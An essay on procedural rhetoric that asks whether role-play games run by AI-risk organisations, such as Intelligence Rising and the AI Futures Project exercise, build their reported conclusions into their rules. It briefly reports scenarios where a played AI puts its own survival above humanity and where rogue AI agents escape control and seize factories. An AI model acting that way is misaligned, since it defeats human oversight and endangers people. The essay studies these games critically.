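# Procedural rhetoric and advocacy intent in games built by AI safety organizations

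## The games and the organizations that build them

Several organizations that worry about advanced AI run role-play games in which people act as governments and AI companies. Players often end up racing to build the most powerful system, some sessions end in catastrophe, and the organizers then report the race as an insight. The organizers feared such a race before they wrote the rules, so players may be finding only what the designers put into the game. This kind of persuasion, through what a game's rules allow, reward and punish, is called procedural rhetoric.

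Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game that three of them helped to design. They list the destabilising effects of AI races first among their strategic considerations, but they also describe the game as dealing with conditions that resemble a race. The lesson could still be right, since a race may well be coming and a game that left it out could be worse. But it's hard to judge how much weight to give a game's ending without knowing how the game works, who builds it and who plays it.

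### How a tabletop exercise works

The two games that matter most here, Intelligence Rising and one run by the AI Futures Project, are tabletop exercises, in which people play decision-makers and talk their way through an unfolding scenario. Emergency planners use the format to rehearse. The EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* describes team members meeting to discuss what each would do in a crisis, usually with a facilitator's help. The facilitator runs the session, tells players what has happened and leads the discussion afterwards.

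Gruetzemacher and colleagues place the tabletop exercise between two other formats that wargamers use, the decision game and the full-scale wargame. A decision game takes an hour or two. Players read a prompt and answer questions about it, and their answers usually don't affect what happens next. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan, with a large staff of note-takers and umpires. One person can manage a tabletop exercise, but the players' choices change the story, so somebody has to decide what each choice leads to.

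In wargaming, adjudication means deciding the results of players' actions. The facilitator can use judgement, roll dice, or work from a matrix that weighs an action against the resources behind it. In some games, a separate group called a white cell adjudicates so that players don't suspect the facilitator of steering the outcome.

AI games often include a technology tree, a fixed chart of the technologies players can develop and the order in which they unlock. After the game, players and the facilitator hold a debrief to discuss what happened and what it means. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) use the debrief to reveal whatever the facilitator had kept hidden. They also ask players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions.

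None of this is unique to AI safety groups. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises for senior government policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played Cabinet members in a simulated AI emergency. The research institute RAND Europe developed the programme with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

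### Intelligence Rising

The game grew out of a role-play in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) tried out an AI strategy exercise with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Both centres studied threats to humanity's survival. According to CSER's own account, *Intelligence Rising*, the three-person game "did not end well". Avin went on to build a game for other people, first with a seed grant and then with collaborators at several universities.

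For about two years the game had hardly any rules. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher let players choose their own roles and do whatever they could think of in the time available, and the facilitator decided what followed. Avin and colleagues counted more than 30 events by early 2020, with 3 to 70 participants each. They reproduce the closing state of one game, in which three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ends in 2035, with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income that keeps most people content, and China preparing to establish a small city on Mars. Someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and sources put their confidence that it is safe at 25% to 75%.

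Free-form play of this sort produced varied stories, but Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns across them. So in the late summer of 2019 the team held a five-day design workshop at FHI and produced the first structured version, a tabletop game with fixed teams, resources and a technology tree. A second workshop followed in February 2020. After the pandemic began, the team moved the game online, mostly onto Google Slides and the chat platform Discord, and tested it from April 2020.

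For the online version, the designers gave each team win conditions and added conditions under which everyone loses. They cut the technology tree to two lanes and introduced "concerns", prewritten harmful consequences of AI applications that players can try to mitigate. In-person games resumed in 2022 with the same digital materials, and in 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects the growing research on how to govern the most advanced AI. CSER now lists five versions, including a board game and a free-form role-play for AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

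CSER says the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay, which exists to oversee the game's development and use, dates from 2022. The game passed to the charity in 2024, according to the preprint of the 43-game paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024).

### One turn

Each turn represents two years. Four teams play, two as states and two as multinational technology companies. In an early structured version that Avin and colleagues describe, the teams were the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese firm Tencent. Each team had two players, who took the roles of president and defence chief in a government, or chief executive and head of the AI laboratory in a company.

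The teams negotiate with one another, and then each makes two kinds of decision.

Each team gets two policy actions a turn, which can be more or less anything it likes. Players in the early games taxed tech companies, broke them up, lobbied governments, poached researchers, spied on rivals, and bargained over data and hardware. The limit of two is meant to make attention scarce. A US government team that wants to regulate at home, sign an agreement with China, and spy on Tencent's research has to put off one of the three for two years of game time.

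The other decision is where to put research capacity, which the 2020 rules represented as units of "talent". A team could assign talent to research, to reach the next technology on the tree, or to development, to turn a technology it already had into products and capabilities. Each unit assigned to a project added one die, and the dice determined whether the project succeeded. Talent could also move between organizations as a result of players' actions, and a company could lose its lead this way.

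In the online version, one lane of the tree covers language and world-modelling, roughly an AI system's grasp of text and of how its surroundings behave. The other covers reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels, with what the designers call radically transformative AI at the top. This can be either AGI, which in the game means a single agent pursuing goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of AI systems that each perform particular tasks.

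Each of the four teams commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen that turn, and may keep its policy actions or research allocation secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, handling the secret ones in private. To resolve policy actions, the facilitator uses four numbers kept for the teams: soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. The outcomes raise or lower these numbers. The facilitator then describes the new state of the world, and the next turn starts from there. A session usually covers ten to fourteen game years in five to seven turns and takes about four hours, including introductions and debrief.

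### Who has played it and who has paid

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Their count excludes later games and games that used the policy tree.

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good, many of whose members work on AI risk. Those games had 20 to 60 players each. In the other 38, an existing group arranged a game for its own members, usually with eight to twelve people. Of these 38, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list seven for think tanks or NGOs, seven for university courses, six for non-academic training courses, six for student groups, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurance companies and three as "other". Twenty-one of the 43 games were in the UK, seven were in the United States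 and eight were fully remote.

In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or AI governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to. At least 39 games had some players with such a background, if only a couple. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this as a reason to find the players' moves realistic, and it probably is one. They also acknowledge that recruiting by word of mouth drew players mainly from circles interested in AI strategy and AI risk. Many players must have already known the designers' worries quite well, and some surely shared them.

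The money comes partly from clients. Gruetzemacher and colleagues record 22 paid workshops and 17 free ones, for a total of 39, one more than the 38 games they describe. They list two outside supporters: the Long Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, and an individual, Ramana Kumar.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI. Thomas Larsen, one of its researchers, founded the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy organization. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones until superhuman AI arrives at the end of 2027. The scenario then splits into two endings, one of which is terrible for humanity.

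According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, experience from more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed the writing of *AI 2027*. The exercise, in turn, starts partway through the finished scenario, in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the system and is running its own copy. Kokotajlo and his colleagues start there because they consider it the last point in their story that comes anywhere near a robust prediction. They expect major governments to consider extreme moves after that point, and the players decide on those moves.

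The exercise is for 8 to 14 people and takes four hours, though one player, in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, recalled an AI Futures wargame that lasted more than six. Other groups can also run the exercise. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, offers a session that starts somewhat later, in January 2028, when a leading American company has an AI that works like a remote employee. The roles there are the US government, the AI company's leadership and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else in the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

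A turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months. A four-hour session of eight turns would cover at most two years, the span of a single turn in the older game, Intelligence Rising.

The other large difference is that somebody plays the AI, which none of Intelligence Rising's four teams does. Steven Adler played it in one session, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dozen people sat around a conference table. The players acting as the US President and the Chief of Staff were directly across from him, and a man playing the entire AI safety community was on his left. A member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated. The AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in the scenario, while the players made choices to advance their characters' goals.

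Adler first rolled dice to determine his character's values. He and the project's staff believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, and the dice represent that uncertainty. He rolled badly, and his AI, though not evil, was instructed to choose its own survival whenever that conflicted with what was right for humanity. Adler acknowledges that he is not a superintelligence, so any plan he could devise for the role was probably worse than a real one's. The archive of his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, dates the post to June 2025.

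The AI Futures Project reports more than 30 runs of the game. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals, reports more than 200 participants, including experts and policymakers. According to the project's staff, most runs end with the development of superintelligence. All runs involve cyberattacks, some involve an invasion of Taiwan, and a few involve a third world war.

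The project takes donations online and through donor-advised funds. Its About page does not name its donors. The project does name many of the people who reviewed drafts of *AI 2027*, including Adler and Ramana Kumar, the individual who helped fund Intelligence Rising.

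## How rules make an argument

The term "procedural rhetoric" comes from *Persuasive Games* (2007), by the game designer and critic Ian Bogost. In the opening chapter, he defines it as "the practice of persuading through processes in general and computational processes in particular". He counts any way of working that follows rules as a process, such as a computer program, a shop's returns policy or a card game. He writes mainly about video games, because a computer can repeat a rule endlessly and people tire of it. But he also includes board games, in which the players carry out the rules themselves, so a tabletop exercise about AI fits the definition too.

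### From a rule to a conclusion

Bogost's first example is *Tenure*, a program Owen Gaede wrote in 1975 for new secondary school teachers. The player has to get through the first year and earn a contract for the next. When Bogost played, a good student called Jack kept turning up late. Bogost talked to him, which pleased the principal, and learned that the maths teacher was keeping the class past the bell. He could confront the maths teacher, complain to the principal, or leave Jack to sort it out and take the punishment, but each option risked upsetting somebody.

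Bogost reads the program as an argument that politics affects everything a teacher does. The argument starts with the rule that the player's decisions change what the principal, the other teachers and the students think. That rule amounts to a claim about how schools work, which could be false.

The player then acts under the rule. Bogost compares this step to Aristotle's enthymeme, an argument with one premise left out. Someone who says "We cannot trust this man, as he is a politician" leaves the audience to add that politicians can't be trusted. In a game, players supply the missing premise through their actions. A player who tries to do what is best for Jack discovers, without being told, that no purely educational decision is available.

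Players experience the argument's conclusion as something that happened to them, which Bogost thinks gives games unusual force. He borrows a scale of vividness from the rhetoric scholar Charles Hill, with actual experience at the top and statistics at the bottom, and places richer simulations just below actual experience. A simulation that only takes in and gives out numbers would sit much lower. His case is theoretical, though, and finding out whether players change their minds takes experiments.

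*The McDonald's Videogame*, by the Italian collective Molleindustria, makes the designer's power easier to see. The player runs the pastures, the slaughterhouse, the restaurant and the head office. Grazing land runs short, and the player has to bribe the local governor to get more. Destroying diseased cows cuts output. Health officers and environmentalists complain, but the player can bribe them too. Bogost says that players can't succeed for long without growth hormones, coercion of poor countries and lobbying, and he reads this as an argument that fast food companies need corruption to operate.

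Players can't learn from Molleindustria's McDonald's game whether a fast-food company can succeed honestly, because Molleindustria decided that honest management would lose. McDonald's could commission a game in which customers desert any company that bribes a governor, and its players would experience that outcome just as vividly.

### What designers include and what they reward

Four years before Bogost's book, Gonzalo Frasca, another designer and researcher, described four levels at which a designer's politics can enter a game in *Simulation versus Narrative* (2003). The most obvious is what the game depicts, meaning its characters, settings and scripted events. Someone could turn the shooting game *Quake* into a fight between Israelis and Palestinians by changing how the characters look, without changing the rules.

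Manipulation rules determine what players can do. *SimCity* has no winning state, so players can build whatever city they like, but its designers could still express a view by including or omitting rules about public transport, race or ecology. *The Sims*, a game about household life, allows same-sex relationships, which a conservative designer could have ruled out.

Goal rules define what players must do to win, and so what the designer treats as desirable. Many people were disgusted that *Grand Theft Auto III* lets players kill prostitutes for money, but Frasca points out that a game that required this to win would mean something quite different. Finally, meta-rules define how players may change the other rules. The designer is still in charge, having chosen to allow those changes.

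Frasca's best example is an imaginary game in which the player organises a strike. A novelist has to decide whether the strikers win or lose, and in *Germinal* Émile Zola made his miners lose. A game designer can make victory possible and also decide how hard it is, for example by setting how often the boss calls the police or the software plants a saboteur in the union. Frasca pictures a library of strike games by people of different politics. Players could win all of them, but the difficulty of each would show how likely its designer thinks social change is.

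Players lose many strikes but never see the designer's judgement about strikes written down. After ten defeats, a player can't easily tell whether she is bad at organising, strikes are hopeless, or the designer merely thinks they are.

Frasca also put a political claim into a game of his own, *September 12th*. As the game scholar Jesper Juul describes it, the game at first seems to be about killing terrorists until none are left. Players then find that killing causes resentment and keeps the violence going.

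### A knife at the airport

Bogost's company, Persuasive Games, released a mobile game called *Airport Insecurity* in 2005. *Persuasive Games*, a three-page essay by Bogost that shares its title with the company and the earlier book, explains how the game works. The player is a passenger at one of the 138 busiest airports in the United States and has to get through the security line without lagging behind or bumping into anyone. The designers modelled the queues on real traffic and waiting times. The game randomly assigns luggage and belongings, which can include lighters, scissors, knives and guns.

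Suppose the player gets a knife. The player moves up as the line advances and eventually reaches the X-ray belt, which has a trash can near it. The player can throw the knife away or put it on the belt and see what happens.

Nothing in the game so far states that airport security is unreliable. A player who is tempted to try the belt supplies that premise by considering the possibility. If the knife gets through, the player has had to put up with the queue and has still carried a weapon to the gate. Bogost thinks the American government wants citizens to believe that they must give up rights to be safe, and he built the game to show how uncertain that safety is.

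The knife got through because of how the game's code determines what the screeners find. Bogost's team used what they could find in public records on screeners' performance, but the government had reportedly begun to classify those figures. The designers therefore had incomplete evidence for the most important number in the game, and players couldn't check it, so a knife getting through in the game isn't evidence that one would get through at a real airport.

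Bogost describes persuasive games as models of the world "in the subjective opinion of the game's designer", and he hopes players will compare the designer's model with their own and notice where the two differ.

### One board, two sets of rules

A rule's effect is easier to notice when the same game also exists with a different rule. Elizabeth Magie's *The Landlord's Game*, the ancestor of *Monopoly*, offers that comparison. According to Magie's *Landlord's Game* patent (1904), she applied on 23 March 1903 and received approval on 5 January 1904. She based the game on the ideas of the economist Henry George. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia (2015) explains that George blamed many social ills on the private ownership of land and proposed a single tax on the value of unimproved land.

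Under the monopolist rules, a player who lands on someone else's lot pays rent. The owner spends the money on another lot, so the other players are more likely to land on the owner's property next time around. They have less to spend each round and more places to avoid, and eventually they go broke. An early lead and some luck with the dice are enough to cause this, even if nobody plays badly.

When the second player lands on the same lot under the single-tax rules, the tax diverts the land's value to everyone's benefit, so the owner can't use it to buy up the rest of the street. All the players gain as wealth grows, and the game ends when the poorest of them has doubled their starting money. Players who were earlier trying to bankrupt that player now need them to prosper. The Public Domain Review's *The Landlord's Game* describes winning under these rules as a collective achievement.

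Both versions have the same board and players. Magie changed who benefits from the land, which in Frasca's terms is a manipulation rule, and what counts as winning, which is a goal rule. Those changes alone made the game end in shared prosperity instead of ruin.

Playing both versions of Magie's game can't establish which one resembles the American economy, because she believed in the single tax and designed the comparison to favour it. In her 1924 patent application, which Inventors Digest's *Whose Monopoly Anyway* quotes, she promised to illustrate how "the landlord has an advantage over other enterprises" and how the single tax would discourage land speculation. A defender of landlords would have wanted a third set of rules, perhaps one in which nobody builds houses unless rents make it worthwhile.

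Sources disagree about when the second set of rules appeared. The Public Domain Review places both sets in Magie's original concept. LandlordsGame.info's *Landlord's Game* dates the addition of "Prosperity", the later name for the single-tax game, to 1932, while Inventors Digest uses that name for the 1924 version. An exhibit on Google Arts & Culture says the 1904 patent mentioned alternative rules, but the examples there are variations such as continuing to play after five trips around the board. It's safe to say that both games existed by 1932, and they may well have existed much earlier.

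### Framing, simplification, bias and deception

People can easily stretch the term "procedural rhetoric" to cover anything they distrust about a game. The airport game helps distinguish procedural rhetoric from some related concepts.

Framing persuades through words, pictures and story. A game relies on framing if changing the story removes its argument. If *Airport Insecurity* took place at a nightclub, with bouncers instead of screeners, players would still queue patiently and sometimes get a knife inside. The argument about screening would remain because it comes from the rules. *Congo Jones and the Raiders of the Lost Bark*, which the Rainforest Foundation sponsored, relies on framing. The player is a monkey who jumps between platforms, dodges flying chainsaws and fights the president of the World Bank. If the president were a dragon and the chainsaws were bats, nothing about deforestation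 would be left. Bogost concludes that the game has no procedural argument of its own, only the rules of *Super Mario Bros.* with new pictures.

Every game also simplifies. A simplification is honest if putting the missing detail back wouldn't change what players conclude. An airport game can leave out the coffee shop, for example, because adding it wouldn't affect what players conclude about the screeners. Designers can also leave out a detail that does matter and stay honest by telling players they left it out.

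*Airport Insecurity* has a more serious omission. Because it assigns weapons at random, no passenger ever leaves a gun at home because of the screening. Deterrence is a large part of the purpose of screening, and a version that included it might make airport security look much better. Bogost's team may have had a reason to leave it out, or they may never have thought of it, which would be unnoticed bias. Asking them about the omission is the way to find out. Designers who had overlooked deterrence would probably be surprised, and they would either change the rule or tell players about the gap.

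Deception depends on what the designers knew and what they told players. It would be deceptive if they knew that real screeners find nine knives in ten, made the game's screeners find only five, and said that the figure came from official records. Nothing suggests that Bogost's team did this. Molleindustria exaggerates too, but few players will mistake its satire for a neutral model of the burger business.

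A game can combine several of these. The term "procedural rhetoric" describes how something persuades, regardless of whether its claim is true or its designer is honest. *The Landlord's Game*, for example, is procedural rhetoric whether or not Henry George was right about land.

The Landlord's Game would also be procedural rhetoric if Magie had never heard of Henry George. Bogost's way of reading an argument from rules works whatever the designer intended, even though his definition describes a practice and so sounds deliberate. One of his examples is a shop website that compares a parcel's delivery date with today's date and rejects any return after 14 days. The programmer may only have wanted a form that worked, but a loyal customer with a broken DVD player still learns from it that loyalty doesn't count.

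In *Encoding Through Procedure*, a thesis on serious games, Robinson (2018) argues that rules can produce meanings nobody expected. A game's rules can therefore persuade players even when its builders have no advocacy intent, that is, no wish for players to leave with a particular view. For example, a game about an AI race can make racing look inevitable even if its designers only wanted it to be fun.

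### Sicart's objection

*Monopoly* is hard to square with the idea that a game's rules make an argument. Charles Darrow, whose version Parker Brothers sold, kept the monopolist rules and dropped the single tax. Magie had meant those rules as a forecast of disaster, as the Public Domain Review notes, but they became the entire point of the game. Families have enjoyed bankrupting one another ever since. If rules carried a fixed message, many more players would have come away wanting to tax landlords.

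In *Against Procedurality* (2011), the game scholar Miguel Sicart argues against the view that a game's meaning lies in its rules and that players merely set it in motion. On that view, anyone who misses the message has played the game wrongly. Sicart thinks players bring their own values and politics to a game, and that its meaning comes from what they do with it. He cites T. L. Taylor's research on players who renegotiate rules and discard the ones designers gave them. He also observes that designers don't seem to trust their rules to convey meaning. Rod Humble, for example, made *The Marriage* to explain marriage through rules alone, then published a text explaining what the rules meant.

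Sicart also complains that proceduralists, as he calls Bogost and his followers, offer little data on actual players, and that their favourite examples are single-player games with only a few possible actions. Players' behaviour is harder to predict when several people play together, each with their own intentions. He also objects on moral grounds to games that use play to deliver a lesson: "The designer, in this case, plays the player." He still sees a place for studying rules, but asks that every analysis of a game's rules come with an analysis of how people play it.

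The most forceful reply to Sicart's objection, *Sicart's 'Against Procedurality'*, identifies a tension in it. Sicart seems to hold that rules contain less meaning than proceduralists think, but he also complains that some games leave players no part in making the meaning, which can only happen if rules do convey messages. The reply concludes that he is really objecting to preachy games, which have the same fault as preachy films and pamphlets. Rules can convey a blunt message. In the 1960s, Robert Abelson wrote a program that simulated the views of the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater by finding a way to blame communists for anything.

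First Person Scholar's *In Defense of Procedurality* rejects the charge that Bogost ignores the player, and Bogost's text supports the defence. He leaves the player to supply the argument's missing premise, and he locates a game's meaning in the gap between its rules and what the player already thinks. Buckenham, in *The usefulness of proceedurality*, mostly agrees with Sicart but values the approach as a method for people who want to make a meaningful game. A thesis on role-playing, *The judgment of procedural rhetoric*, gives players a larger part than Bogost does, because it holds that they piece the argument together and change it as they play.

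None of this answers the problem of *Monopoly*, where players understood the rules and drew a different moral. Sicart is right that nobody can predict from a rule book what players will believe. But players' interpretations don't change what the rules produce. Under those rules someone goes bankrupt, whether players are delighted or appalled, and they can reach shared prosperity only by changing the rules.

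### When players invent the moves

Most of this dispute concerns games with a fixed list of moves. In Intelligence Rising, however, a policy action can be almost anything, and a player may propose a treaty that no designer thought of. It seems the rules can't contain an argument about a move nobody foresaw.

Frasca discusses an even more open form, the forum theatre of the Brazilian director Augusto Boal. Actors perform a short play about an oppressive situation, then perform it again while audience members take over the protagonist's role and improvise a way out. Boal cared more about starting a debate than finding a solution. But he had already decided that the situation was oppressive, and audience members replace the victim, so someone who thinks the supposed oppressor is in the right has no obvious role to take. The opening scenario and list of roles in an AI exercise can restrict players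 in the same way, however freely they play.

Roles also function as rules. Frasca remarks that a child pretending to be a soldier is following a rule to behave like a soldier and not like a doctor. An adult playing the US President follows a similar rule and fills in the details from their own beliefs about presidents. Sicart's objection is strongest here, because the designers didn't write those beliefs. When a group of players who worry about AI races ends up racing, the beliefs they already held may partly explain why.

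When players invent a treaty that the rules did not foresee, the facilitator has to decide whether it holds. Bogost describes a customer who brings a broken DVD player back to a shop a week late, pleads with the clerk and gets a refund. He thinks a clerk who makes this exception is applying other rules, perhaps one about keeping good customers or one about avoiding a scene. The facilitator similarly applies some idea of how governments treat their promises, and that idea becomes a rule of the game for that turn.

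Players can argue with a facilitator but not with a computer, and another facilitator might rule the other way. Such differences may partly explain why Avin and colleagues had trouble finding patterns in their early free-form games. But players couldn't have read the facilitator's rule about a treaty in advance, because the facilitator made it only when the treaty came up. A player who wants to know whether a treaty could stop an AI race may only be learning whether the facilitator believes in treaties.

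## Games that explore, games that teach and games that persuade

Whether a facilitator's belief in treaties spoils a game depends on what the builders want from the game. The belief hardly matters if a government wants its staff to learn how inspectors check a treaty, but it could ruin an exercise meant to find out whether officials would keep a treaty under pressure.

Builders use an exploratory game to learn something, such as what officials would do if they found out that a treaty partner had cheated. They want a record of what the officials did and why, and care less about what the players learn. The game fails if the rules settled the answer beforehand or if nobody wrote down what happened, but not if the officials did something dull.

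In a teaching game, the builders already know the answer and want players to learn it. *Designing A Strange Game* (Worman, Frelinger and colleagues, 2023) describes one such game, which introduces players to the theory behind the use of nuclear weapons. The game would fail if players didn't learn the theory or learned a false version of it.

The builders of a persuasive game have a view and want players to share it or act on it. They may not know whether the game will persuade anyone, but they aren't using it to test the view. A game meant to win support for a treaty fails if players are no more supportive afterward, even if they have learned a lot about inspections.

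Teaching and persuasion both change beliefs, so they must differ in which beliefs they change. For example, informed opponents of a treaty would agree with its supporters on how inspectors count warheads, but not on whether their country should sign.

Lists of wargames' uses tend not to name persuasion openly. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives the main uses as teaching, exploration and analysis. CNA's *What People Think Games Are About* (2025), from an American defence research organization, includes "socializing a concept", which means getting people used to an idea. People also confuse exploring with teaching. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) criticizes the same confusion about computer models, which researchers can use either to reason about something very uncertain or to package what they already know.

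### What a policy game can show

Elizabeth Bartels, who designs national security games, distinguished four types of games that inform policy in her 2020 doctoral dissertation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them as system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. Each type supports a different, fairly modest conclusion.

In a system exploration game, experts show how they think a problem works and how it may develop. If a dozen China specialists play out an AI race that ends in a blockade of Taiwan, the organizers learn what those specialists expect, though the specialists could all be wrong.

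An alternative conditions game varies the circumstances in which players decide. Organizers might run the race once with treaty inspectors and once without. If players cheat only when there are no inspectors, the inspectors may be the reason, but with only one run of each, the result could easily be due to chance.

Players of innovation games look for options that break with the status quo. One session can be enough, because a player only has to think of a good idea once. Finding out whether the idea would work takes other research.

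In an evaluation game, organizers judge players against a standard, such as warning the president within an hour. The organizers learn how well the players did, but not whether an hour was the right limit.

None of this lets organizers conclude that a race is likely. Bartels made a similar point in 2017 in War on the Rocks, a national security website, where she wrote that a game can't credibly predict how a new weapon will perform and recommended combining games with modelling and exercises. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, and focused ones produce more specific hypotheses. "What happens in an AI race?" is a very broad question, so it fits the first group.

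### An exploration and a recommendation

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND exercise about advanced AI and presents it as exploratory. RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with officials, former officials and analysts playing the senior national security team that advises the US President. In the first turn, a cyberattack on robots, drones, driverless cars and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were taking over factories.

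The research team asked which issues players would try to settle, which capabilities they would wish for, and which plans they would want to have ready. The players' answers depended heavily on who had attacked. They saw an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately. They also disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. In Bartels's terms, the exercise is mostly system exploration. Smith and colleagues may give future players a way to trace the attack quickly, which would move the exercise towards what Bartels calls alternative conditions.

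But the exercise is less open-ended than it seems. Smith and colleagues say they "chose to lean into" the loss of control over AI, while acknowledging that it's unclear how this would happen. Players therefore couldn't discover whether AI agents would escape. Two of the research questions also asked what players lacked, so the exercise was always likely to produce a list of things for the government to build, though the team could still learn what players would put on it.

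In October 2025, Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo described *AI 2027* as a "descriptive forecast" in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. They promised that the organization's next big project would be "prescriptive", showing roughly how they thought the US government should act, with a policy playbook to argue for it.

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* introduces the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios' *First look* (2026) accordingly reported it as a prescription.

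This is a written scenario, so readers don't make any moves, but its writers still learned from it. Turner and Kokotajlo wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI reached the level of a superhuman coder. They then realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology didn't exist, so they went back and added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it. This changed their policy priorities, so even open advocacy can involve some exploring. But the organizers of an exploratory game can't go back to the first turn and add what the players turn out to need for a good ending.

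When a recommendation is open, readers at least know what to argue with. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028. A commenter in the EA Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that much of the plan was too "out there" to persuade policymakers.

### The two purposes of Intelligence Rising

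Intelligence Rising is harder to classify. In 2020, Avin and colleagues described its purposes as exploring possible futures and training AI developers and policy professionals to reflect on social and ethical challenges. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues again listed exploring plausible AI futures, but gave the second purpose as raising awareness of the catastrophic and existential risks of advanced AI (existential risks threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future). They also called the game "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", but considered it useful for exploration because players can do almost anything.

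Raising awareness is partly teaching. Players learn that the most advanced AI takes enormous computing power, and that companies can lose their research to hackers. Few experts would dispute either lesson.

The scale of the catastrophic risk is more contentious. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that AI researchers had no consensus on AI's long-term impacts. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw a growing consensus that developers must learn to give AI systems appropriate values before deploying the most powerful ones. They added that not all governments and developers were acting accordingly, and that governments must understand how grave the problem is. The first question they asked about their 43 games was which insights "need to be communicated to decision-makers and policymakers". Researchers who ask this want policymakers to believe something, so a game that helps convey it is at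 least partly persuasive.

There are reasonable arguments that one session can both explore and persuade. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Utopia or Oblivion?* defines futures studies as exploring what could be in order to shape what will be, a definition that includes both purposes. Duke and Geurts, in *Policy Games for Strategic Management*, want to combine the rigour of systems analysis with the creativity and communicative power of structured group work. A more practical argument is that busy people may be more willing to give up four hours for a game that teaches them something than for one that only collects data on them.

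The best evidence that Intelligence Rising explores is that its facilitators changed their minds. They describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, yet over years of games they grew more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. It seems unlikely that they designed the game to teach that view.

But exploring and persuading require different things of a session. All four of Bartels's types involve collecting data, yet the facilitators of Intelligence Rising filled in their record form for only 17 of the 43 games. A teacher can manage without records, but a researcher needs them to find out how often treaties held.

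The debrief has a similar problem. Avin and colleagues use it to challenge the facilitator's biases and to help players internalise what they have learned. If a player says that the treaty would never have collapsed so quickly, the facilitator has to decide whether the player has found a fault in the game or missed its point. A facilitator with a lesson to deliver will be tempted to conclude that the player missed the point.

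A session can probably both teach and explore if it does so on different questions. Designers can teach players that AI companies get hacked, and then explore what sort of treaty the players invent. But if they have fixed the speed of AI progress to make a point about it, they can't use the same game to explore how fast AI will advance.

### Faster than the designers expected

When the designers of Intelligence Rising built the first structured version in 2019, they made AI advance faster than their own median estimates. (A forecaster whose median is 2050 thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2050 as after it.) Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they did this partly to give players an experience that would lead them to conclude that progress might be faster than they expected, and partly for the practical reason that a short timeline keeps the world's politics familiar.

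In 2020, Avin and colleagues gave a longer list of reasons for assuming a fast timeline. They said that they couldn't realistically run a role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100, that role-play works best when effects are large and uncertain, and that a fast timeline makes the game more engaging and dramatic. They also argued that decision-makers would need to be prepared if AI did transform the world within decades. They acknowledged that rapid progress was "in no way certain" and said they stressed this bias in every debrief. They didn't list changing players' expectations as a reason.

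A player might arrive thinking that AGI is at least fifty years away, find her team about to deploy it after five turns (ten years of game time), and go home thinking that AGI could arrive before her children leave school.

She may well have learned something from the speed of progress in the game, but it was still a persuasive rule, because the designers wanted to change what players believed about the real world. Their own estimates allowed for progress that fast, so if she had never considered the possibility, she now has a more accurate picture. A game can present a scenario its designers don't expect, just as a company can hold a fire drill without expecting a fire. But the designers didn't know that progress would be this fast, and they thought it would more likely be slower. They also gave the same push to players who had already thought carefully about timelines.

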